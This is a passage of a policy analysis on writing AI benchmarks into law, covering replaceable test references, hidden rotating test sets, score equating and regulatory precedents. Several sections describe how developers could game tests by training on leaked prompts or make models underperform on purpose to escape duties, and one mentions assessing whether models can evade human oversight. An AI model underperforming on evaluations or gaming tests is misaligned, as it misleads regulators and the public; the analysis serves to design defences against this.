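To judge how well tests can measure a risk, a drafter can ask whether different laboratories get the same result, whether new questions produce similar scores, and whether a good score predicts less harm in use. If the answers are mixed and the harm is severe, it is safer to treat the risk as one that tests can't yet measure well. Help with fraud is a mixed case, because test prompts can measure refusals fairly reliably but nobody has a good count of the resulting fraud. An authority with little capacity could start by requiring scores on FraudPrompt-400 without a pass mark.

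AI-assisted braking in cars is a mature case. Engineers can measure whether the car stops and how fast it is going if it hits something, and these measurements mean the same on a test track as on a road. Coglianese and Crum think it is reasonable to hold such a system to the standard test for any brakes. Because a failure can kill, a regulator using the table would require a pass mark, a safety process and checks on the road.

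The test conditions still need care. Coglianese and Crum describe a 2018 crash on a dark road in Arizona, in which a self-driving car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but could not classify her. A test that used only adult dummies in daylight could miss a fault like that. The rule could read: "The vehicle shall stop before the target in each test in Annex A. The tests shall include adult, child and cyclist targets, by day and by night. The manufacturer shall investigate any failure to brake on the road and report it to the authority."

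Methods for testing whether a model can evade human oversight are still immature. The six benchmarks in the study by Prandi and colleagues had no questions on this ability, which could cause extreme harm. A pass mark would give the public false confidence. A suitable rule might read: "The provider shall assess whether the model can evade human oversight, using state-of-the-art methods that are valid and reproducible. An evaluator appointed by the authority shall carry out a separate assessment. The provider shall not release the model until the authority has reviewed both assessments and the provider's reasons for considering the risk acceptable."

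This rule is expensive to enforce, and two competent evaluators may disagree about the same model. The authority could also require every developer to report results on one or two specialised tests, which would show over time whether the scores predict anything. If they do, the authority could set an enforceable minimum score on one of those tests, as American regulators did with salmonella.

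## Wording the reference so that the test can be replaced

Who can replace a named test, and how quickly, depends on how the drafter words the citation. The table gives six ways to cite FraudPrompt-400 or a successor. Drafters can combine them, for instance by putting an expiry date on a static reference.

| Device | Sample wording | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|
| Static reference | "The model shall score at least 95 per cent on FraudPrompt-400, version 1.0. No other version applies until the authority adopts it by amending this rule." | Whoever can amend the rule |
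| Dynamic reference | "The model shall score at least 95 per cent on the latest version of FraudPrompt-400 at the date of assessment." | The test's owner |
| List in an annex | "The model shall reach the minimum score on each test in Annex A. The Commission may amend Annex A by delegated act." | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Designation by notice | "The provider shall run the tests that the authority designates by public notice. A notice takes effect 90 days after publication." | The authority |
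| Equivalence clause | "The model shall score at least 95 per cent on FraudPrompt-400, version 1.0, or the provider shall demonstrate with another test that the model refuses to help with fraud at least as reliably." | Each company, if the authority accepts its evidence |
| Expiry date | "The duty to use FraudPrompt-400 ends on 31 December 2028 unless the authority renews it and publishes its reasons." | Nobody has to act for the test to lapse |

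### Dated references in American safety rules

A static reference cites one dated version of a test, and later versions have no legal effect until somebody amends the rule. Companies know exactly what they have to pass, and a public body has approved the whole test. The disadvantage appears years later, when the test is out of date and nobody has found the time to amend the rule.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has had this problem for decades. A 1970 law gave it two years to adopt industry standards without the usual public consultation, and it adopted many. After that, it needed a new rulemaking to update any standard that employers had to follow. OSHA (2004) counted about 200 cited standards in its rules for general industry and maritime work. Publishers had replaced or withdrawn most of them, some were more than 60 years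 old, and many were out of print.

OSHA treated it as a trivial breach if an employer followed a newer version of a standard that was at least as protective as the old one. But the employer first had to find the old version and compare the two, and OSHA then had to make the same comparison.

Even deleting obsolete references was slow. In November 2004 OSHA tried to remove five, including a 1942 specification for drinking fountains and a 1951 specification for riveted oil tanks, both of which their publishers had withdrawn in the 1970s. OSHA used a direct final rule, a fast procedure that takes effect automatically unless someone files a significant objection. The US Chamber of Commerce objected and asked OSHA to keep the old standards as options for compliance (OSHA, 2005). OSHA had to go back to the ordinary procedure, and the deletions took effect almost nine months later than planned.

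Other references of that age are still in force. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists a 1944 safety code for building work and a 1970 manual on industrial ventilation among the documents that OSHA's rules cite. It also shows that the construction rules still rely on 1970 limits for airborne contaminants.

An old specification for drinking fountains probably does little harm, because fountains are no more dangerous now than they were in 1942. A fraud benchmark would go out of date much faster, because fraudsters change their methods and developers learn the questions.

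The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, studied the problem in 2011. Its Recommendation 2011-5, printed in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012), collects the methods that agencies had found useful. Some agencies joined standards committees to learn about revisions early. Others used direct final rules for uncontroversial updates, or declined to penalise companies that followed a newer version of equal quality. The Conference advised agencies to publish the principles behind such decisions, so that every company knows what an agency will accept.

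The Conference also asked Congress to consider a faster route. Anyone could petition an agency to adopt a revised standard, explaining the changes, the costs and the benefits. The agency would publish the petition and invite comments. If it found the update beneficial and consistent with the rule's purpose, it could adopt the revised standard without the other steps of a rulemaking. An AI law could copy this procedure, but the Conference would have let the agency decide whether to act on a petition, so a drafter should add a deadline: "The authority shall publish the request within 14 days and shall accept or reject it, with reasons, within 90 days."

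The Conference advises drafters to check whether a cited document is mandatory or merely advisory, and this applies directly to benchmarks. OSHA's drinking-fountain standard consisted entirely of "should" recommendations, so OSHA could never have enforced it. Researchers write the instructions for most benchmarks for other researchers, so a drafter can't assume the instructions will work as legal duties. The rule should specify which settings and scoring steps are binding.

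People should also be able to understand the basic rule without opening the cited document. Bremer, in *Incorporation by reference in an open-government age*, calls access the greatest challenge of the practice, because readers have to find a separate document, and sometimes pay for it, to learn what the law requires. If a benchmark's questions are secret, they can't read the whole document even by paying. The rule itself should therefore state what the test measures, how it is scored and what counts as a pass.

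### Letting the test's owner update the law

A dynamic reference always points to the current version of a test. If the owner of FraudPrompt-400 replaces half the prompts on Monday, companies must pass the new version on Tuesday, and no official has to do anything. This is attractive because AI changes so quickly.

The main objection to a dynamic reference is that it hands lawmaking to a private body. Suppose version 2.0 is harder, and a chatbot that scored 96 per cent on version 1.0 now scores 88 per cent, below the legal minimum. The chatbot becomes illegal to sell although neither the product nor the statute has changed. Voters did not choose the test's owner, and the chatbot's maker may have no way to appeal against the owner's decision. The owner could also make the test easier, perhaps because the companies it tests help to fund it. According to the Administrative Conference of the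 United States, US federal agencies cannot use dynamic references and must cite a specific version.

A drafter can answer much of this objection with a notice period and a veto: "A new version applies six months after its owner publishes it and notifies the authority, unless the authority rejects it within three months." Companies then have time to try the new version and complain about it, and a public body is responsible for letting it through.

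Under a veto, a new version takes effect unless the authority objects. An authority with too few staff would let every version through unread, and the owner would in effect still be writing the law. The drafter could instead require the authority to approve each version, but then an authority that did nothing would leave the old test in place, as OSHA did. It makes sense to use both rules. Replacing 50 of the 400 prompts with similar ones could take effect unless the authority objects, while a new scoring rule or pass mark should need its approval because it changes what companies must do.

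### Lists that officials can amend

If a list of tests sits in an annex, the legislature can set the duty and the criteria for choosing tests, and leave the choice to officials. In the EU, the usual instrument is a delegated act. The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts one. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, either Parliament or the Council can then veto most delegated acts within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. These checks give a change to the annex more legitimacy than an update by a test's private owner, but the change will rarely take less than six months.

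An agency can publish a notice much faster, but the notice gets less scrutiny. A few officials could impose a poor test on a whole industry without any legislator seeing it. The statute should limit this power, for example by requiring the agency to consult independent experts, publish evidence that the test meets set quality criteria, and give companies time to prepare. The statute must also make the notice legally binding. The Administrative Conference warned agencies not to avoid the work of updating a rule by putting mandatory standards in non-binding guidance.

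An AI law could use both an annex and notices. The annex would list the risks that companies must test for and the criteria a test has to meet. Notices would name the tests and their versions, which change more quickly.

### Equivalence clauses and expiry dates

An equivalence clause lets a company use a better test without waiting for officials to amend the requirement. Two of the rules described earlier work similarly. The AI Act accepts "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and China's 2024 document let providers substitute their own measures if they could prove the same effect.

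Equivalence is hard to prove for AI benchmarks. OSHA could compare two specifications for the same oil tank line by line, but two fraud benchmarks may share no prompts, and a score of 95 per cent on an easy one can be weaker evidence of safety than 80 per cent on a hard one. A company with a weak model has an incentive to find an easy test and call it equivalent, while a company with a strong model may not bother to propose an alternative, since the named test is already a reliable way to get approval.

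The clause is more useful if it requires the company to run both FraudPrompt-400 and the proposed alternative on the same models and submit all the results. If models that do badly on FraudPrompt-400 pass the alternative, the authority has a reason to reject it. The authority should also publish each alternative it accepts. Otherwise only large companies with specialist lawyers will know which tests they can use.

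An expiry date requires people who want to keep a test to show that it still works. Under an ordinary static reference, the test stays until people who think it has stopped working persuade an official or a legislature to remove it. This difference matters because even a withdrawn standard can have defenders, as the OSHA case shows.

When the named test expires, companies could be left with no duty to test at all, so the general duty to evaluate the model should continue. The wording must also cover models that have already passed, because otherwise it would be unclear whether products on the market were still legal. A clause might read: "An approval based on FraudPrompt-400 remains valid for 12 months after the test ceases to apply." Authorities may also come to renew the test out of habit, so the sample wording in the table requires them to publish their reasons.

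### Taking credit ratings out of American rules

The slow removal of credit ratings from US financial rules shows how long a private measure can stay in regulation when it has no expiry date. A credit rating is a private agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Regulators used these grades in many rules as a simple test of whether a bond was safe. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high grades to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Lizarraga (2023), then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the ratings that markets and the government had relied on as "highly misleading".

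In 2010, Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which required federal agencies to find the references to credit ratings in their rules and replace them with another standard of creditworthiness. The SEC completed some of this work in December 2013 (notes to its *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*) but did not finish until June 2023, almost thirteen years after the Act (Commissioner Peirce, 2023, *Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act*). The last rule took three attempts in 15 years, by the law firm Davis Polk's count (*SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M*).

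That rule, Regulation M, restricts people who are selling new securities from buying them in the market to push up the price. It made an exception for bonds with a good credit rating. The SEC couldn't just delete the words "credit rating", because it still needed a way to decide which bonds qualified. The SEC's *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023) replaced the old exceptions with new ones based on other standards of creditworthiness. For ordinary bonds, the new standard is a financial model's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. The SEC had to defend this measure against the charge that people could manipulate it too.

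A benchmark that several AI rules cite could become hard to remove. If a procurement rule uses FraudPrompt-400 to rank bids, a consumer law uses it as a pass mark and a bank regulator uses it to decide which chatbots need extra checks, each would need a different replacement. A drafter can make the test easier to replace by citing it in only one place and stating its purpose there, for instance "to establish how reliably the model refuses to help with fraud". A later official would then know what a replacement has to measure.

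In Section 939A, Congress also gave agencies one year to review their rules but set no deadline for changing them. The SEC had a clear legal duty to act, but it took until 2023 to finish.

### A basket of benchmarks for the EU

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities", which bring the heaviest duties, as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a detailed way to measure them with an updatable set of tests. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

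They proposed a basket of six benchmarks and worked through an example with four of them, using scores from 33 models in early 2025.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Weight in the formula | GPT-4o | Best of the 33 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions with ten possible answers | 2.60 | 73.5% | 81.3% |
| GPQA-diamond | Questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 3.27 | 43.9% | 71.7% |
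| MATH-level-5 | The hardest level of a mathematics benchmark | 2.30 | 47.6% | 95.2% |
| HumanEval | Simple programming tasks | 1.98 | 90.2% | 97.0% |

The weights come from principal components analysis, a method for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. The researchers put the four benchmarks on a common scale, by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its spread, and found the weighted sum that varied most between models. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so this single sum captured 69 per cent of the variation in the scores. They interpret this sum as general capability. To score a model, they write each of its four results as a fraction, multiply it by the weight in the table, add up the products and subtract 5.25.

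The study uses GPT-4o's score, about 0.99, as an illustrative threshold. Nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o itself. The weights look unequal mainly because scores are more spread out on some tests than on others. Once the tests are on the same scale, each contributes between 23 and 26 per cent, so an ordinary average would give almost the same ranking. The study recommends a simplified version if the authority wants something easier to explain.

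A basket of benchmarks makes it easier to replace a test. In checks the researchers describe as preliminary, about 96 per cent of all pairs of models stayed in the same order when any one of the four benchmarks was removed. An authority could therefore retire one benchmark without greatly changing which models are covered, which it can't do if the law names only one test.

In this example, the ranking also depends on test settings that the formula doesn't cover. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. Under a law that used these results, it would have avoided the heaviest duties because of a poorly chosen setting. The study therefore recommends that the regulator publish exact instructions for running each test.

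To save money, the study also proposes to stop testing any model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro. A developer could then avoid the extra duties by underperforming on only one test. It would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the authority got a much better result using the developer's stated method, the authority's result would count.

By July 2025 the researchers considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic threshold than GPT-4o, which they had used in February. An early version of o1 scores 2.79 on the formula, and setting the threshold there would reduce the number of qualifying models from nine to two, out of 33. The choice of reference model therefore matters far more than the exact weights. A statute that had fixed GPT-4o as the threshold would have needed amending within five months.

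The tests are becoming less able to separate the best models. The top scores on MATH-level-5 and HumanEval were already above 95 per cent in the 2025 data, and the researchers thought HumanEval might be saturated. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reported that leading models clustered between the high 80s and 90 per cent on MMLU-Pro by May 2026. The study counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. Scores of 90 per cent don't meet that definition, but some questions may have wrong answer keys, so the study lets the regulator set a lower maximum.

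Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended updating benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. A companion study, Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), concluded that the same schedule should "likely be extended" to safety benchmarks. It proposed that a multidisciplinary expert group add new tests and retire old ones. It also recommended counting harmful behaviour alongside capability, because a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. This would correct a weakness in a threshold that rises with the best models, since a model that could help with a cyberattack in 2025 does not become harmless when a better one appears.

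However, a six-month cycle is too short for delegated acts, because the objection period alone takes three months. The Commission would need to set the method in a delegated act and then update the tests by notice, and the AI Act would have to give it the power to do so.

### The Commission's unused power

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the computing threshold and supplement the benchmarks, but only "when necessary". The Commission decides when that is, and the article sets no date.

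In July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief national governments that September on its plans for the computing threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, MLex reported from an internal document that the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk had become a low priority for the year (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). A review of the computing threshold stayed on the priority list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). LexisNexis explained that the Commission could order its work this way because it chooses when to act if a law sets no timetable.

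By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had asked it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office began to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

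The threshold does not appear to have changed since. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives the original figure and names no benchmarks. Standards are unlikely to fill the gap soon, because the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In November the AI Office presented a review of new capabilities and incidents to the Act's advisory forum, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, but such a presentation does not change which models the law covers.

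The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. With a stable threshold, companies know in advance whether they are covered, and raising it would release some developers from safety duties. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to give its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it decided to keep the threshold or just hasn't got round to changing it.

EU legislators know how to set a date. When they amended the AI Act in 2026, they required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on overlaps between the Act and existing product laws. A power to update tests needs the same treatment, with a duty to decide by a fixed date. The duty should be to review the test and publish a decision, which can be to leave it alone. For the fraud rule, the clause could read:

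"The authority shall review each designated test by 1 March and 1 September every year, with advice from independent experts. Within two months of each date, it shall publish a decision to keep, replace or remove the test, with its reasons. If it does not publish a decision in that time, the test's pass mark ceases to apply and providers shall instead demonstrate by state-of-the-art methods that their models reliably refuse to help with fraud."

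The last sentence stops companies from benefiting if the authority misses its deadline. Without it, a company that disliked the test would have a reason to lobby for delay.

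## Keeping the test content fresh and hidden

Replacing a named test takes an official decision, even under a well-drafted review clause, but replacing its questions can be routine. In a *rotating test*, the tester changes the questions on a schedule but keeps measuring the same property. A *hidden test set* is a set of questions that developers can't see before or after testing. A tester can do one without the other, for example by publishing new questions every month or keeping the same secret ones for ten years, but the two work best together.

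Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) private and publishing its design (the quality it should measure and the evidence that scores reflect it). The College Board handles the SAT in a similar way, keeping live questions secret but publishing the exam's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues would also hide scoring thresholds, but a regulator can't, because a company has to know what mark the law requires.

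### How a round works

Suppose an authority turns FraudPrompt-400 into a hidden, rotating test with a pass mark of 90 per cent. The first two steps below come before any testing, and the other four repeat in every round.

1. Define the quality. The authority writes down what counts as help with fraud, what the test leaves out and how to score borderline replies. Whoever writes next year's prompts needs the same definition, or the test will slowly drift.
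2. Write a large pool. The authority commissions 12,000 prompts from several groups of writers, who cover each kind of fraud and include harmless requests that resemble it.
3. Draw a sample. A computer picks 1,200 prompts at random, with a fixed number for each kind of fraud so that no round is mostly phishing.
4. Run the test on the tester's machines. The developer hands over the model and gets back a score, without the prompts or the replies.
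5. Retire exposed prompts. A prompt that a developer may have seen never counts towards that developer's score again.
6. Equate the scores. The authority checks whether the new sample is harder or easier than the last one and adjusts the pass mark.

The early steps follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Varied questions make one quirk of wording less likely to affect the whole result, and a larger set can detect smaller differences between models. The network also recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

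If every round exposed its prompts, this pool would last any one developer ten rounds. A company submitting four new models a year would use it up in two and a half years, so the authority has to budget for new prompts from the start. A prompt that one company has seen may still be new to another, unless the two share a contractor or exchange information about the tests.

### AILuminate's two sets of prompts

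The nonprofit MLCommons already runs a test much like this one. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable reply to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including self-harm, violent crime and non-violent crimes such as fraud. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first version split 24,000 English prompts at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can use the practice set to find weaknesses. MLCommons published a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the official set confidential and uses only that set to grade systems. It also holds prompts in reserve to rotate into the official set and to look for signs that developers have tuned their systems to the old prompts.

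The practice and official sets come from one random draw, so they should be about equally hard, and a developer can roughly predict its official grade from its practice score. But the shared draw also makes the practice prompts a close guide to the hidden ones, because the same three suppliers wrote both sets and could submit several variants of one original prompt. A model trained on the practice set might therefore do well on the official set but still fail with requests in another style.

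MLCommons relies on rules to prevent this. It discourages techniques that raise a score without making the system correspondingly safer, and it can permanently ban a system from the benchmark. A regulator who copied this approach would have to detect such training and prove it. Having different people write the two sets would be safer, but the regulator would then have to do more work to make scores on them comparable.

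MLCommons also hides part of its scoring method. A group of AI models judges the replies, and a developer with a copy of those models could install them in its chatbot to block every reply they would mark down, which would give the chatbot a perfect score without making it perfectly safe.

Keeping a test secret can't stop a company from submitting one model and selling another, so MLCommons requires a developer that advertises a result to offer the system with the same weights, instructions and safety features it had when tested. Any law that relies on a hidden test needs an equivalent rule.

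MLCommons (2026) is building a system that will use statistics to determine when to retire a prompt. The method, item response theory, comes from exams such as the SAT. It estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. If every model now refuses a fraud prompt, that prompt no longer helps to compare them, so MLCommons can drop it and then check whether the fraud category needs more prompts. Dropping easy prompts makes the test harder, so a regulator that has set a pass mark has to adjust it. A prompt can also leak on its first day, long before the statistics reveal it, so known exposure should be a separate reason to retire a prompt.

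MLCommons reports that AILuminate scores 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a scheme for rating benchmarks, against a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks assessed. MLCommons is describing its own product, though it accepts that AILuminate will degrade too. It plans to let volunteers from its member organisations and vetted members of the public write prompts. This should make the prompts more varied, but anyone who writes a prompt has seen it, and people from Google and Meta helped to develop the first version. A regulator should keep employees of tested companies away from prompts in current use.

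### Two projects at the US standards agency

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testing service that separates the people who supply a test from those who run it. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit a model. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their margins of error.

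The service started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the tests concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so none measures whether a chatbot is safe. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests.

A drafter could copy the division of labour now. A banking regulator knows a great deal about fraud but probably has no AI laboratory, so it could write the prompts and leave the testing to a neutral body. NIST's service is voluntary, though, and NIST warns users not to expect similar performance on new data or to treat a result as an endorsement. A law that made one of these scores a condition of sale would go against that advice.

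DualChem, released in October 2026, is much closer to a safety test. Scale AI built it with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the NIST body that began as the AI Safety Institute. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for legitimate research or to cause harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they were generally about 50 per cent accurate, with the best at roughly 67 per cent. Even when models recognised that a question could be dangerous, they usually answered it.

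The government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts informed the scope and question categories, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company withheld the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

Six hundred questions are enough to measure performance roughly, but not to rank systems with similar scores. At a score of 67 per cent, the margin of error from the choice of questions is almost four points either way. The set is also small for rotation. An authority that used 200 questions a round would run out after three rounds, and the margin for each round would be more than six points.

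Keeping the questions secret also does little to prevent deliberate underperformance, because a company could train its model to do badly at hazardous chemistry in general without seeing any of them. The tester has to counter this, for instance by trying different prompts and settings to draw out the model's best performance, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for capability tests.

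### PeerBench and the problem of timing

AILuminate and DualChem both depend on trust in whoever holds the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system meant to spread that trust across many people. Anyone with verified credentials can write a private test. Before the results come in, the writer commits to a hash of the test, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Every registered model takes the test once. At least three reviewers rate the test's quality, and better tests count for more in a model's overall score.

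PeerBench retires old tests as new ones arrive, then publishes the retired questions, the models' answers and the reviews. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the writer didn't swap the questions after seeing which models did well. The fingerprint can't show that the questions were good, or that the writer never passed them to someone at an AI company. To guard against those problems, PeerBench relies on reviewers and on deposits that participants lose for misconduct.

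In the review system, a reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, so a specialist who is the only one to spot a serious flaw could lose standing for it. The working prototype sends questions to developers' own servers, although the proposal calls for a sealed environment.

Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, which any rotating test will face. The fairest arrangement is to write the questions before the models come out, test every model at the same time and never use those questions again. But a company that finishes its model the day after a session has to wait for the next one. Testing on demand avoids the wait, but models that arrive in different months get different questions, and a developer's new model may benefit from questions that testing an earlier model exposed.

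The prototype favours testing on demand and treats a new model's score as preliminary until every test in use when it entered has been retired. This suits a public ranking, but a regulator deciding who may sell a product should prefer fixed sessions, perhaps every two months, so that companies seeking the same approval have their models tested on the same questions.

### When rotation makes gaming unprofitable

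In the earlier cost example, a point cost 1 unit to gain through test-specific work and 5 through general safety work. Rotating the questions removes some of the test-specific gain. The share that survives is the *carry-over*, *c*. A company has to gain 1/*c* points on the old questions to keep one point on the new ones, so a lasting point from test-specific work costs 1/*c* units instead of 1.

| Carry-over (*c*) | Cost of a lasting point through test-specific work | Cost through general work | Cheaper route |
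|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | Test-specific work |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5 | Test-specific work |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | General work |

General work becomes cheaper only when 1/*c* is more than 5, so carry-over must be below 0.2. That threshold depends on the relative costs. If a general point cost 20 units, carry-over would have to fall below 0.05 before rotation changed the company's choice.

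The gain from training on old prompts is also limited. A chatbot that scores 82 can gain at most 18 points on them. At a carry-over of 0.25, at most 4.5 of those points would transfer to equally hard new prompts, so the chatbot would score at most 86.5 and miss a pass mark of 90. Rotation can therefore defeat some gaming even above the threshold, unless the company has several old versions to train on.

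Hiding the new items matters as much as changing them. Even if nothing carries over between versions, the company can train on each one if the authority publishes it before testing. Going from 82 to 90 this way costs 8 units a round, while general work that lasts costs 40 once, so training on each version costs less in total through the first four rounds and the same by the fifth. If the new version is hidden, the company can't train on it, and the table applies immediately.

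Rotating the test content also achieves nothing if only the first result counts, because a company with permanent approval has no reason to care how its model would score next year.

How far carry-over falls depends on how much the new prompts differ from the old. If the writers only change the name of the bank in a phishing request, almost all of the gain will carry over. New kinds of fraud, other languages and requests spread over several messages should reduce carry-over. But high carry-over isn't always bad, because a model that has learned to recognise fraud will keep its gains too. To check whether a model has learned this or just the style of the test, the authority can change the style as well as the questions. If a model keeps six of its eight extra points on new prompts in the usual style, but only two when the same requests arrive in long, untidy conversations, it has probably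 learned the style of the test.

Uncertain scoring can also help. Truong and colleagues review economic theory in which an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. Under certain assumptions, including that the developer is cautious and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does, this leads the developer to spread its effort and can work better than any fully transparent scheme. For the fraud test, the authority could publish the full list of frauds and vary how many points each one carries. Developers would then find it harder to focus on a few high-scoring frauds, as American teachers did with the few standards that predictably carried most of the marks.

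### Adjusting the pass mark

A new set of prompts may be harder than the old one, so the same score can mean different things. *Equating* corrects for this. The authority gives both versions to a few reference models and compares their scores. If the models average 84 per cent on the old version and 79 per cent on the new one, the new version looks five points harder, so the authority lowers a pass mark of 90 to 85.

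This works only if the old score was accurate. Suppose contamination had inflated the 84 by three points. The reference models' true score was then 81, so the new version is only two points harder and the pass mark should be 88. The regulator set it at 85, so it will approve models that ought to fail. If the same thing happened at every rotation, the standard would drop by another three points each time, even though it would look constant in the regulator's records.

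The best protection is to use reference models whose training ended before the old prompts were written, and to keep copies that nobody can retrain. But these models gradually fall behind the ones the authority has to judge. This matters because a flat five-point adjustment may not suit every level of performance. The reference models' failures rose from 16 to 21 per cent, or by about a third. If failures at the pass mark also rose by a third, they would go from 10 to about 13 per cent, and the new mark would be 87 instead of 85. The two methods give nearly the same mark when the reference models score close to the pass mark, so the authority should replace the models when their scores are too far from it.

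AILuminate builds a comparison of this kind into its grades. MLCommons divides a system's percentage of unacceptable replies by a reference percentage, which is the worse of the results from the two best-scoring small, open models. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". If a chatbot gives 5 per cent unacceptable replies and the reference is 4 per cent, the ratio is 1.25 and the grade is "Good". A harder set of prompts would tend to raise both percentages and leave the grade unchanged.

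However, Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time. If the reference fell to 2 per cent, the same chatbot would have a ratio of 2.5 and drop to "Fair" without having changed. That encourages progress in a voluntary scheme, but a law requiring a grade of "Good" would become stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. A drafter can keep the standard constant by fixing the reference models and requiring a formal decision to replace them.

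Chance also affects every score, because 1,200 prompts are only a sample of the requests that people could make. The usual formula for the margin at 95 per cent confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of prompts. If a model passes 90 per cent of 1,200 prompts, the margin is about 1.7 percentage points either way, so its true pass rate could be from about 88.3 to 91.7 per cent.

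For models near the pass mark, the result is partly luck. A model with a true rate of 89 per cent has about a one in seven chance of scoring 90 or more. If its developer may try five times with fresh samples, the model will probably pass at least once. The authority should therefore limit retests, or judge each model on all its attempts together. It could also give borderline models a second sample of 1,200, which cuts the margin of error to 1.2 points. To be confident that a model's true rate is at least 90 per cent, it should require a score of nearly 92.

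Chance affects the equating too. With 1,200 prompts in each version and one reference model, the five-point difference between 84 and 79 has a margin of error of about three points.

Adding prompts won't correct scoring mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues considered errors by the AI judges the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's results. MLCommons has since cited research in which disagreement between evaluators accounted for 44 to 61 per cent of the variation in safety measurements. MLCommons plans to send the hardest cases to qualified people, and a regulator should do the same before rejecting a model that fails by only a few prompts.

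### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

A company that scores 89 per cent has failed 132 of the 1,200 prompts. If the prompts are secret, it can't tell whether all 132 answers were bad or a faulty judge marked some good ones down. Researchers and the public can't check either. This is a serious objection to hidden tests, especially when a result can keep a product off the market.

Wohnig and colleagues suggest rotating exam board members from different institutions, publishing statistics on the topics and difficulty of each release, and publishing all items once they are retired. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and how, and why it was included. A test written into law should also allow appeals, in which an independent expert reads the disputed prompts and replies in confidence.

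Publishing retired items shows outsiders what kind of questions the authority asked, but too late to help a company that failed because of a bad question. It also gives developers more material in the style of the live test, which may increase carry-over. Publishing a random tenth of the retired items, the same share that MLCommons published of its practice set, would still reveal much about the quality of the questions and give developers less to train on.

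The other practical objection is that hidden questions don't stay hidden. As Truong and colleagues point out, a student can memorise only a few exam questions, while a tester who uses a company's online interface sends the company every question in full. The company could store the questions and train on them, deliberately or by accident. Testing the model on the authority's machines avoids this, but a company may be reluctant to hand over the model, its most valuable asset. The alternative is a contract that forbids the company to keep the questions, backed by inspections and a rule that any question sent through the interface counts as exposed.

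Whether a leak changes the result depends on its size. Suppose a model has a true rate of 88 per cent and answers every leaked prompt correctly. If a tenth of the sample has leaked, its expected score is 89.2 per cent and it will usually fail. If a fifth has leaked, its expected score rises to 90.4 per cent and it will usually pass.

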